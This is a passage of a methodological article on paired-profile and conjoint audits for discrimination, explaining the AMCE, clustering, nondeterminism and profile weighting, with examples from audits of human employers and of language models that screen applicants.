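# Paired-profile and conjoint audits of AI decision systems for discrimination

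## What an audit with fictitious applicants tries to find out

A paired-profile or conjoint audit is an experiment that tests whether a protected attribute changes a decision when nothing else in the application changes. Protected attributes are characteristics on which the law forbids unequal treatment, such as race, sex, age or disability. The researcher invents applicants, randomly assigns their protected attributes, submits their applications and compares the decisions. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. Researchers now also apply it to AI systems, mostly large language models, that score job applications or recommend loans.

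Suppose a company's screening software advances 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The software may be reacting to race, but the two groups may also differ in schooling, work experience or credit history. Correlated attributes such as these are more common in one group than another and may themselves affect the decision. Some can act as a proxy for race, meaning that the software produces a group difference through them without receiving the applicant's race. The same two percentages could occur in any of these cases.

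### Why records of real decisions leave the question open

Researchers usually separate the explanations with a regression, which estimates the gap between groups among applicants whose recorded attributes match. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) applies this method to confidential records of nearly nine million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants, a rate about 9 percentage points higher than for white applicants. Every application in the sample had gone through government-backed underwriting software, which recommends approval or denial and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. Controlling also for credit score, loan size relative to the house's value, debt payments relative to income, and several other factors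 reduced it to 2 points.

Those last 2 points could reflect lenders treating Black applicants worse, or something the lenders knew and the researchers did not, such as an applicant's cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues could check this by running the same kind of regression on the software's recommendations. The software had no access to race, yet it was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded attributes, so the records miss things that differ by race. The researchers also found that the unexplained gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders, and they concluded that 2 points overstates the role of unequal treatment. This seems right, but even with data this good, the analysis doesn't measure how much of the gap is due to race itself.

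Statisticians call this difficulty omitted-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) points out that it is usual in studies of discrimination, because hardly anyone can measure every factor that enters a decision. Adding more controls can introduce another error, which the paper calls included-variable bias. Under redlining, for example, American lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. A regression that held neighbourhood constant would find no racial gap, because lenders used neighbourhood to exclude people. Jung and colleagues also analysed records of 2.2 million police stops in New York, comparing pedestrians with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white ones, and the disparity was substantially larger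 than in a standard regression with every available control.

A control can also carry the effects of discrimination that happened somewhere else. If employers turn a person away because of race, that person may fall behind on debts and end up with a lower credit score, which makes them look riskier to a lender. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) describes such controls as "baking in" earlier discrimination. An audit should hold the credit score constant if the aim is to learn how the lender behaves, but not if the aim is to measure the full disadvantage of being Black in the mortgage market.

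### Writing the applicants

Fictitious applicants solve this problem. Because the researcher writes the applications, the researcher knows everything the decision-maker sees, including details such as cash reserves that could be missing from data on real applicants. If the researcher then assigns each group's names to the applications at random, schooling and experience will be the same in both groups on average.

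Fictitious applicants also help with a conceptual problem. It is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race and leave the rest of their life as it was. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes the common solution, which is to ask about the race that the decision-maker perceives. A researcher can change perceived race by changing the signal, meaning the words that indicate an applicant's group, such as an explicit label, a name, a club or a way of writing. Each application then has two potential decisions, Y(b) if the decision-maker takes the applicant to be Black and Y(w) if white. The quantity of interest is the average difference between them, E[Y(b) − Y(w)].

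Researchers estimate it with three main designs, which differ in how many attributes they vary.

In a matched pair, two applications are alike except for the signal being tested. A correspondence audit sends such pairs in writing to people or systems that decide on applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of CVs, with a Black-sounding name on one CV and a white-sounding name on the other. Only one model favoured the white-sounding names.

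A factorial vignette design varies several attributes independently of one another, and a full factorial design uses every combination. For example, a loan application with two races, two sexes, three credit histories and two income levels gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 profiles, each describing one fictitious applicant. If a lender judges all 24, the researcher can measure the effect of race and whether that effect is larger for applicants with poor credit. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another.

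Full crossing, which tests every combination of attribute values, soon becomes impossible as attributes are added. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ profiles, which is more than a million. In a conjoint design, the researcher draws the value of each attribute at random for every profile, and the decision-maker rates the profiles or chooses between them. Few combinations occur twice, but the researcher can estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) well. The AMCE is the change in the decision when one attribute is switched, averaged over a stated distribution of all the others.

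### Two audits of human employers

Before correspondence audits became common in American labour economics, researchers often sent actors to job interviews. They matched the actors on height, weight, dress and dialect, and trained them for days. Critics objected that two matched people still differ in many ways, and that actors who know a study's purpose may act in ways that produce the expected result. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided both problems by sending employers fictitious résumés instead of actors.

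Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. For most advertisements they sent four CVs, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one CV in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked in a street survey that people associated them with the intended race. Of the 4,870 CVs, those with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of experience.

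Bertrand and Mullainathan also reported that a stronger CV helped white applicants more than Black applicants. It raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white applicants and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants. The evidence for this interaction between race and CV quality is much weaker than the evidence for the main racial gap. The two gains differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 1.6 points given about 1,200 CVs in each of the four groups. A test's detection floor, the smallest effect it can reliably find, is a good deal higher for interactions than for the average effect.

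Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, this time to find out which companies discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with a Black-sounding name on one application in each pair and a white-sounding name on the other. They randomised sex, age, work history and other details independently of race and of each other, so the study combines a matched-pair audit for race with something close to a conjoint design.

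In Kline and colleagues' audit, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names within 30 days. That gap of 2.1 points is 9% of the Black contact rate, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had found a gap of 50%. The two percentages differ mostly because Kline and colleagues' applicants heard back almost three times as often, which makes a similar gap in points much smaller relative to the contact rate. Readers may want to check whether a study reports the gap in points or relative to the contact rate.

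Averages over many decision-makers can also hide differences between them. Men and women did equally well overall in this experiment, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 points. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside vendors whose software ran the companies' hiring websites, and took this as a sign that screening algorithms did not drive the differences between companies.

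Both studies record only the first reply, so neither can show who would have got the job. Kline and colleagues note that an audit can miss bias at later stages or among applicants with other levels of qualification.

### When the decision-maker is a language model

The most obvious change is that an audit of a model can collect far more decisions. Kline and colleagues collected on average about 770 per company, and no more than eight per vacancy. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs, or more than 48,000 CVs, for a single model.

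An auditor can also send a model the same application twice. An employer who received two identical CVs under different names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent visibly different CVs to each advertisement and relied on averages. A language model that starts each request afresh has no record of the last one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) removed the names from applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, then submitted each application under a range of names. Differences between the answers to an application therefore cannot come from the rest of its content.

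A difference between the paired applicants' results can still come from chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same application would then always get the same answer. But commercial model services do not give fully repeatable answers even at zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *GYROval* (2026) cites the lab's demonstration, in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different texts. After the lab changed the software so that how requests were batched no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were the same.

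Differences in wording between runs don't always matter for an audit, since two differently worded answers can contain the same decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities directly and found that run-to-run variation was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This variation is most worrying for borderline applicants, because they fall in that middle range and even a small effect of a name could change their outcome.

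Temperature zero can also hide or exaggerate a gap between names. If a model's probability of answering yes is 0.58 for one name and 0.53 for another, the answer at temperature zero is yes for both, and the gap disappears. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny gap becomes yes for one name and no for the other. Some recent models don't offer the choice. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. With any of these models, it makes sense to submit each application many times and average the answers.

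Audits of language models tend to be less realistic than the two field experiments with employers. Those employers believed the applicants were real and handled them in the ordinary way. An audit of a language model usually relies on instructions written by the researcher and leaves out the cut-offs, other software and human reviewers of a working hiring system. It can measure the effect of a name very precisely, but it doesn't establish whether the same effect would appear in a working system.

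### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and a paired test bears on only one of them.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it in employment. Kline and colleagues count it as disparate treatment when an employer lets an applicant's perceived race influence the decision to contact them, whether the reason is dislike of the group or a belief about its average productivity.

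Disparate impact means that a rule treats everyone alike on its face but leads to worse outcomes for one group without adequate justification. The employer's motive is irrelevant. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. This excluded most Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with doing the job well.

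A paired test tests for disparate treatment. If someone had run one on Duke Power with two employees who differed only in race, both or neither would have had the diploma. The company would have treated them identically, and the test would have found no effect of race, even though the Court held the policy illegal. The same would happen with software that screens on a proxy.

Bohren and colleagues measured how much a paired test can leave out. They asked hiring managers to rate three sets of CVs. The first had white-sounding names and the work experience white applicants typically have. The second had Black-sounding names and the same experience. The third had Black-sounding names and less experience, based on an earlier field study in which employers rejected Black applicants more often. The difference in ratings between the first two sets, the comparison an ordinary audit makes, was small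 and statistically insignificant. The difference between the first and third sets was about a fifth of a standard deviation, even though the researchers had told the managers why the experience differed.

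## The immigrant-admission experiment: how a component effect is defined and estimated

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) comes from political science, where researchers wanted to know which facts about a person sway voters and citizens. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, online 2013, in print 2014) defined it, set out the conditions for estimating it and applied it to two experiments on Americans. Researchers who audit language models now use the same definition, often with the same estimator.

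In the larger experiment, a sample of American adults acted as immigration officials. Each respondent saw two fictitious immigrants side by side, chose one to admit and rated both from one to seven, then did the same for four more pairs. The profiles had nine attributes: gender, education, language skills, country of origin, profession, job experience, employment plans, reason for applying and earlier trips to the United States. A computer drew their values at random. The design allowed about 900,000 different profiles, and respondents judged 14,018.

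The smaller experiment, from July 2012, used 311 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They chose between pairs of would-be presidential candidates who differed in religion, college, profession, income, race or ethnicity, age, gender and military service. Each worker saw six pairs.

### Aliasing

Earlier survey experiments usually changed only one or two attributes at a time, but changing one attribute often leads respondents to assume differences in others. Hainmueller and colleagues give the example of a 2008 experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, in which respondents read a news story about an immigrant from either Russia or Mexico. The researchers altered only his face, name and country of origin. Readers may still have assumed that a Russian and a Mexican differ in education, language or religion, and we can't tell from the experiment which of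 these assumptions produced a difference in their reactions. Hainmueller and colleagues call attributes whose effects can't be separated in this way "aliased".

Their remedy is for the profile to state education, language and anything else readers are likely to assume, and to vary each independently. A reader who sees that the Mexican immigrant has a graduate degree no longer has to guess the immigrant's education. This only works for attributes that the profile includes, and researchers can't keep adding attributes for human respondents. Hainmueller and colleagues cite consumer research in which people made worse decisions once a task had more than ten attributes.

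Some aliasing remains whenever the signal is a name. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) reports a conjoint audit in which seven language models chose among five fictitious doctors. Six were small open-weight models and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, so all were far from the current frontier. The doctors varied in patient rating, fee, experience and several other attributes, and their names signalled gender and ethnicity. Female names raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.5 percentage points. But among names meant to signal the same gender and ethnicity, the models chose some more often than others, by more than chance would explain. The names therefore signalled something besides gender and ethnicity, and Gillani and Baig advise against reading the estimates as precise effects of either.

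### What the respondents chose

In the immigrant experiment, a bachelor's degree instead of no formal education raised the chance of admission by 18 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. Using an interpreter instead of speaking fluent English lowered it by 16 points. Of all the attribute values, having no plans to look for work lowered the chance of admission the most.

Country of origin, the attribute closest to what discrimination law protects, mattered less than earlier research had suggested. Only immigrants from Sudan, Somalia and Iraq did significantly worse than those from India. The gap between German and Iraqi immigrants differed with respondents' ethnocentrism, which Hainmueller and colleagues had measured at least three weeks earlier in a survey asking how respondents rated their own group against groups with many immigrants. The gap was 12 points among the less ethnocentric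 half of respondents and 17 points among the more ethnocentric half.

In the candidate experiment, being Mormon instead of having no religion lowered a candidate's support by 14 points, with a standard error of 3. Gender made no detectable difference and race very little, but with only 311 respondents this is weak evidence that race didn't matter. Race had six values, as religion did, so the standard errors for race were probably also about 3 points, which is large enough that the experiment would often miss an effect smaller than about 8 points.

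### The definition

Suppose the question is how much a degree helps an immigrant. Take an immigrant with a degree and one particular rival, and find the probability that respondents admit the immigrant. Do the same for an immigrant who has no degree but is otherwise identical, against the same rival, and subtract. Then repeat this for every other combination of the immigrant's remaining attributes and the rival's attributes. The AMCE is the weighted average of all these differences, where the weight of each combination is its frequency in the profile distribution. As a formula:

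AMCE = Σₓ p(x) × [Ȳ(1, x) − Ȳ(0, x)]

Here x is one combination of values for everything except the attribute under study, and p(x) is its frequency. Ȳ(1, x) is the average decision when the attribute has the value of interest, and Ȳ(0, x) is the average decision when it has the reference value. If the decision is yes or no, the average is a probability.

The frequencies p(x) are part of the definition, so researchers who use different frequencies estimate different quantities. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a good reason not to, such as matching real applicants. They also warn that a researcher could pick weights that exaggerate a preferred result.

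*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) uses an especially simple version of this calculation. Its profiles have five attributes with two values each, so for any one attribute, the other four form 16 combinations. Each combination has a weight of 1/16, and the result is then averaged over 18 models.

The difference in the square brackets compares two decisions about the same applicant, and a human respondent can't make both without noticing. Randomisation lets us estimate the average difference without asking anyone to make both decisions. Among profiles with the attribute, the average decision is the sum of Ȳ(1, x) over all combinations x, each weighted by how often it occurs among those profiles. The average for profiles without the attribute is calculated the same way, using Ȳ(0, x) and the frequencies among those profiles. If a computer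 drew the attribute independently of everything else, both sets of weights equal p(x), so subtracting the second average from the first gives the AMCE.

The estimator is therefore a difference between two averages. A linear regression with an indicator for each attribute value except the reference values gives the same answer, and it estimates the effects of all the attributes at once. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, prove that independent randomisation makes each coefficient equal the corresponding AMCE even when attributes interact, so using the regression doesn't assume that their effects on the respondent simply add up.

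### A worked example

A hypothetical screener decides which job applicants advance to an interview. It advances 60% of graduates in each of two groups, A and B. Among applicants without a degree, it advances 40% in group A and 30% in group B. Graduates make up 70% of the applicants in group A and 30% in group B.

| Group | Graduates who advance | Non-graduates who advance | Share who are graduates | All who advance |
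|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 70% | 54% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30% | 39% |

The overall rates are 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39, so a comparison of outcomes alone would show a gap of 15 points.

Now an auditor sends the screener fictitious applicants and gives half of each group a degree. The screener advances 50% of the profiles in group A (the average of 60% and 40%) and 45% of those in group B, so the AMCE of being in group B is −5 percentage points.

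The other 10 points come from the difference in degrees. The share of graduates is 40 percentage points higher in group A, and a degree raises the chance of advancing by 25 points on average (20 in group A and 30 in group B), which gives 0.40 × 25 = 10 points. Whether those 10 points are fair depends on whether the job needs a degree. That is a question of disparate impact, which the audit doesn't address.

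The −5 also depends on the auditor's choice to give half the profiles a degree. If only 30% had one, as among group B's real applicants, it would be −7.

### What an average can hide

In the example, the screener treats graduates of the two groups identically and puts non-graduates of group B at a 10-point disadvantage, so the AMCE of −5 points is not the effect for any individual applicant. If the screener had instead favoured group B by 10 points among graduates, the AMCE would be zero, although group membership would affect every applicant.

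Something similar may happen with language models. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found minimal average discrimination against minority groups in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, but the model weighted the same signs of productivity differently for different groups.

Hainmueller and colleagues define the average component interaction effect as the AMCE of one attribute at one value of a second attribute, minus its AMCE at another value of the second. In the worked example, being in group B has an effect of 0 for graduates and −10 for non-graduates, so the interaction is 10 points.

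Interactions are harder to estimate. Being a doctor instead of a janitor raised the chance of admission by 22 percentage points among immigrants with no plans to look for work, but by only 7 points among those with a job contract. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that respondents took the profession as a sign of who might need public benefits. This explanation is plausible, but each estimate has a standard error of 6 points. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the 15-point difference between them has a standard error of about 8.5 points and could be due to chance.

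The sign of an AMCE can also differ from the majority's preference, because the AMCE averages over both the direction and the strength of preferences, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes. Suppose two of three models put group B at a disadvantage of 2 points and the third favours it by 10. The average is 2 points in favour of group B, although most of the models disadvantage it.

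### Do the assumptions hold for a language model?

The difference between the two averages equals the AMCE only under three assumptions. Hainmueller and colleagues tested them as far as they could on the immigrant data. The assumptions need testing again when the respondent is a language model that answers each request in a separate session.

The assumption of **stability and no carryover** requires a respondent to make the same choice between the same two profiles regardless of when the pair comes up and which profiles came before. People could easily violate this, for instance by comparing later immigrants with an earlier one. In the experiment, the penalty for using an interpreter ranged from 13 to 19 points over the five rounds, and chance could easily explain the variation.

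When the auditor submits each profile in a separate session, the model has no earlier profiles to compare it with, so carryover isn't a problem. Carryover can occur if the auditor puts several applicants in one conversation or tests a system that keeps a memory between sessions.

Stability is less certain. Gillani and Baig gave each model the same choices five times at a temperature of 0.7. The most common answer made up 73% of answers for the least consistent model and 99% for the most consistent. An auditor can treat the model's probability of choosing a profile, rather than any single answer, as the outcome, and then assume that this probability stays the same during the audit.

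An AI system's answers may change over the course of an audit. Providers update their models, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, warns that drift over time is systematic but looks like noise in data from a single period. Answers can also shift within a day, because the batching effect that Thinking Machines Lab found depends on how busy the server is.

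Neither problem biases the comparison if the auditor sends the profiles in random order, as *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* did. If the auditor instead sends all of group A's profiles one week and all of group B's the next, an update in between could look like discrimination.

The assumption of **no profile-order effect** means that swapping the left and right profiles does not change which immigrant the respondent picks. The interpreter penalty was 15 points for the first profile and 17 for the second, a difference again within the range of chance. Language models often violate this assumption, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* measured a small advantage for the applicant listed first. An auditor can avoid the problem by presenting one profile at a time. If several profiles are shown together, randomising their positions keeps position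 from favouring either group, and the estimate becomes an average over positions.

Hainmueller and colleagues shuffled the order of attributes within each profile across respondents and found no significant differences, although the estimated interpreter penalty ranged from 10 to 23 points depending on the row in which the attribute appeared. The 18-model study kept a fixed order, so its results apply to that order. Gillani and Baig reversed the order of the lines in their doctor profiles in one part of the audit, which moved the main effects by at most a few points.

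**Randomisation.** The attributes a profile receives must be statistically independent of how the respondent would answer. The researcher guarantees this by drawing the attributes at random, whether the respondent is a person or a model.

If a model refuses to judge applicants from one group more often than those from another, the applicants who remain are no longer comparable, even if their attributes were randomly assigned. In Gillani and Baig's audit, models declined to choose in only 0.39% of responses, and unreadable answers were unrelated to the doctors' attributes. Gillani and Baig had to exclude a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, because it used up its output limit on reasoning and never answered in the required format, so their results don't show whether that model discriminates.

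### Combinations that the researcher rules out

Randomisation must also give every combination of interest some chance of appearing. Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out some combinations in the immigrant experiment. Only immigrants from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia could be escaping persecution, and only immigrants with at least two years of college could be doctors, research scientists, computer programmers or financial analysts. The researchers thought that a research scientist with no schooling was too unrealistic for respondents to judge meaningfully.

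These restrictions make some attributes correlated again. Immigrants with more education now have prestigious jobs more often, so a simple comparison by education would also include the effect of the job. Researchers can instead compare immigrants within each profession and then average the differences, weighted by the known frequencies of the professions. A regression can do this if it includes interactions between education and profession.

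The comparison has to exclude professions that have no immigrants without schooling. The 18-point benefit of a bachelor's degree over no schooling therefore applies to janitors, nurses, teachers and the other professions open to both education levels, but not to doctors.

The restriction on persecution similarly limits the estimate for country of origin. No German in the experiment was a refugee, so the experiment can't show whether respondents would treat a German refugee better than an Iraqi one. Adding respondents wouldn't help, because the design excludes that comparison. The estimated penalty for Iraqis is based only on comparisons between immigrants who were seeking a better job or joining family.

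Auditors of hiring systems face the same choice. If they include career breaks for childcare only on women's CVs, the profiles are more typical, but they can no longer find out whether the system treats men and women with such a break differently.

Studies are also harder to compare when they restrict profiles differently. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) used the original experiment's nine attributes to build 10,000 pairs of immigrant profiles, which they gave to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now at least two generations out of date. One sample prompt includes a German construction worker escaping persecution, a combination the original experiment would have excluded. The models therefore judged some kinds of profiles that the human respondents never saw, so comparisons between humans and models on country of origin or reason for applying are not quite like for like.

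Mao and Zhao didn't estimate AMCEs either; they used a multinomial logit, which assumes the decision-maker picks the profile with the highest utility, subject to random error. Its coefficients grow when a decision-maker is more consistent, even if the relative importance of the attributes stays the same. The coefficient for being male was −0.13 for humans, −0.34 for GPT-3.5 and −0.52 for GPT-4, where a negative value means a preference for women. The coefficient for a college degree was 0.92, 2.22 and 2.41, respectively. Relative to a degree, gender therefore had about the same weight for GPT-3.5 as for humans, and about one and a half times as much for GPT-4.

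### What is being sampled?

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary across repeats of the study with new samples. The immigrant experiment sampled people, and each person judged ten profiles. Those judgements aren't independent, because someone who prefers a highly skilled immigrant in one pair will probably do so in the next, and choosing one profile in a pair means rejecting the other. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore clustered the standard errors by respondent, which allows for any dependence among one person's answers and assumes independence only between people.

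An audit of one language model has only one respondent, so the auditor can't cluster standard errors by respondent and shouldn't treat each answer as coming from a new person. The auditor has to decide what would change if the study were repeated. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, prompt wordings and repeated answers as samples from a larger set, so using more of them reduces the error. It treats the model and the temperature as fixed choices, and a researcher should report how the result changes under other choices.

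For an audit, the items are profiles or base CVs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test of a language model as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set of questions. The variance of the average score is then

(V + W/K) / n

where n is the number of questions and K the number of answers to each. V is the variance between questions in their average score, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. In a paired audit, the "score" is the difference between an application's results under two names.

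Repeating a question reduces only the part of the error that comes from W. In Miller's example of yes-or-no scores, where the probability of a yes is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so an auditor who needs a larger reduction must add CVs.

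Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeats. It removes W, but in the same example it triples V, because every probability becomes either 0 or 1. The total is the same as for a single answer at the normal temperature. Miller recommends using the model's token probabilities directly where they are available, which removes W without changing V.

Auditors need to sample several prompt wordings, because with only one they can't tell how much the result depends on it, however many profiles they use. They also need a control, because some answers will change even when the wording doesn't. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared three equivalent wordings with three identical requests, and the identical requests produced unstable answers in 20 of 320 cases.

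### Clustering in audits of models

Repeated answers to the same CV are correlated, as are repeated answers from the same person. *GYROval* gives the standard correction, the design effect, which is 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 CVs, submits each one ten times and finds a correlation of 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, so the 10,000 answers contain about as much information as 1,100 independent ones.

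Ignoring this clustering can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the unclustered one on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. The same could happen in an audit that creates thousands of applications by putting new names on twenty base CVs.

Showing the model the same CV under both names can also make the estimate more precise. The strength of the CV affects both scores, so it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. If the scores under the two names have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the difference is only 5% of what it would be with separate CVs. The auditor should then cluster by CV, computing the average difference for each CV and estimating the standard error from the variation between those averages.

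How to cluster the data depends on the claim. Gillani and Baig clustered by choice set, the group of five doctors that a model sees together. This accounts for two facts: a model can pick only one of the five, and all seven models saw the same sets. Their 95% confidence interval for the effect of a female name, 1.8 to 3.2 points, applies to further choice sets with the same names. An interval for female names in general would have to be wider, because the study used only four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity, and the names within a group also differed.

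Claims about language models in general are harder still to support, because each model then counts as one cluster. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Even a panel of 18 models falls in this range, so it supports firmer conclusions about those 18 models than about models outside the panel.

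### Stopping early

Survey researchers usually pay for a fixed number of respondents, but someone auditing a language model can add another thousand requests in minutes, which is tempting whenever a result falls just short of significance.

Molitor and colleagues simulated how often repeated testing produces false positives. They generated conjoint experiments in which no attribute had any effect and ran an ordinary significance test after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. At the 5% level, about 35% of the experiments produced a false positive at some point. Each test was valid on its own, but repeated testing gave the researcher many chances to stop on a false positive.

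They replace the ordinary test with one that remains valid no matter how often the researcher checks the results. The test keeps a running score, starting at 1, of the evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game without favourable odds, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can therefore check the score continually and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. For regressions with clustered data, the guarantee is approximate and improves with sample size. In the simulations, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

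The calculation uses the same regression and clustered standard errors as before, but the intervals are wider. Molitor and colleagues computed both kinds of interval for an existing experiment in which 18,021 people in 15 European countries chose between asylum seekers. The ordinary confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, and the new intervals excluded it for 20. But the new intervals would have let a researcher stop collecting responses much earlier for the larger effects. One effect of the reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800.

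Stopping early saves more of the sample when the researcher planned cautiously, for an effect smaller than the true one. If the true effect is 25% larger than the one the study was designed to detect, stopping early saves over 20% of the planned sample on average. If it is twice as large, the saving is close to 65%.

The method requires independent clusters. In the asylum experiment these were people, but in an audit of a single model they would have to be newly drawn profiles or CVs. Running the same fifty CVs repeatedly would eventually give a very precise estimate for those fifty, but that estimate might not hold for others.

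Waiting for significance also makes little sense if the aim is to show that a system does *not* discriminate. For that case, Molitor and colleagues suggest stopping once the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it contains zero. The auditor first has to decide how large an effect would matter. Gillani and Baig chose 1.5 points in advance, but they could not show that the effect was within that limit for any of the nine combinations of gender and ethnicity they compared with white men. For Black men the estimate was only 0.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 2.1, so the audit was too small to determine whether the effect was within the limit.

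## The study of women candidates for Congress: why the mix of profiles changes the answer

In the screener example, changing the share of graduates moved the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of group membership from −5 to −7 points. In an experiment on American voters, women running for Congress appeared to face no bias, a disadvantage or a considerable advantage, depending on the frequencies of the other attributes.

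In *The Contingent Effects of Candidate Sex on Voter Choice*, Ono and Burden (2017) investigated whether voters react to a candidate's sex itself or to traits they infer from it, such as weaker leadership. In March 2016 they showed each of 1,583 American adults ten pairs of fictitious candidates, five for president and five for the House of Representatives, and asked which candidate in each pair the person would vote for. The profiles had 13 attributes: sex, age, race, family, experience in office, a personality trait, party, area of expertise, popularity, and positions on abortion, immigration, defence and the budget deficit. A computer drew every value independently and with equal probability, so all 9,953,280 combinations were equally likely.

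Being a woman lowered a candidate's support by 1.3 percentage points overall. The effect was −2.42 points for presidential candidates (95% confidence interval from −3.96 to −0.88) and −0.09 points for congressional candidates (−1.71 to 1.48). Ono and Burden concluded that the bias against women was limited to presidential elections.

These averages depend partly on the opponents. When two women or two men face each other, one of them must win, so sex can't affect the average result. About half the pairs were of this kind. Among pairs with one man and one woman, Ono and Burden found a disadvantage for women of 2.5 points, twice the overall figure. Similarly, when an AI system chooses between two applicants, the measured effect of race will be smaller the more often the audit pairs applicants of the same race.

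Other experiments suggest the opposite. Schwarz and Coppock's *What Have We Learned about Gender from Candidate Choice Experiments?* (2022) reanalysed 67 studies from around the world and found that being a woman raises a candidate's support by about 2 percentage points on average. The studies differ in their countries and respondents, but also in the profiles they use, which could explain some of the disagreement.

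### Candidates who hardly exist

Making every option equally likely produces some profiles that are unusual among real politicians. Two-thirds of the Republicans in Ono and Burden's experiment were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2021) compared the profiles with the members of the 115th Congress, which sat from 2017 to 2019. Only 3 of that Congress's 296 Republicans were pro-choice or neutral, according to an anti-abortion group's scorecard.

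Ono and Burden had anticipated the problem, so they repeated their analysis without the most implausible combinations, and the results stayed almost the same. But the remaining combinations were still equally frequent, which is far from true in Congress.

De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore distinguish two quantities. The **uniform AMCE** gives every combination of the other attributes the same weight. The **population AMCE** weights each combination by its frequency in a population the researcher cares about, such as real candidates or real job applicants. In their review of political science journals from 2014 to 2018, 88% of conjoint studies used equal probabilities, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

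To see when the two quantities differ, let D(x) be the effect of the attribute for one combination x of all the others. Let p(x) be the frequency of that combination in the population and u(x) its frequency when all combinations are equally likely. Then

population AMCE − uniform AMCE = Σₓ [D(x) − D(x₀)] × [p(x) − u(x)]

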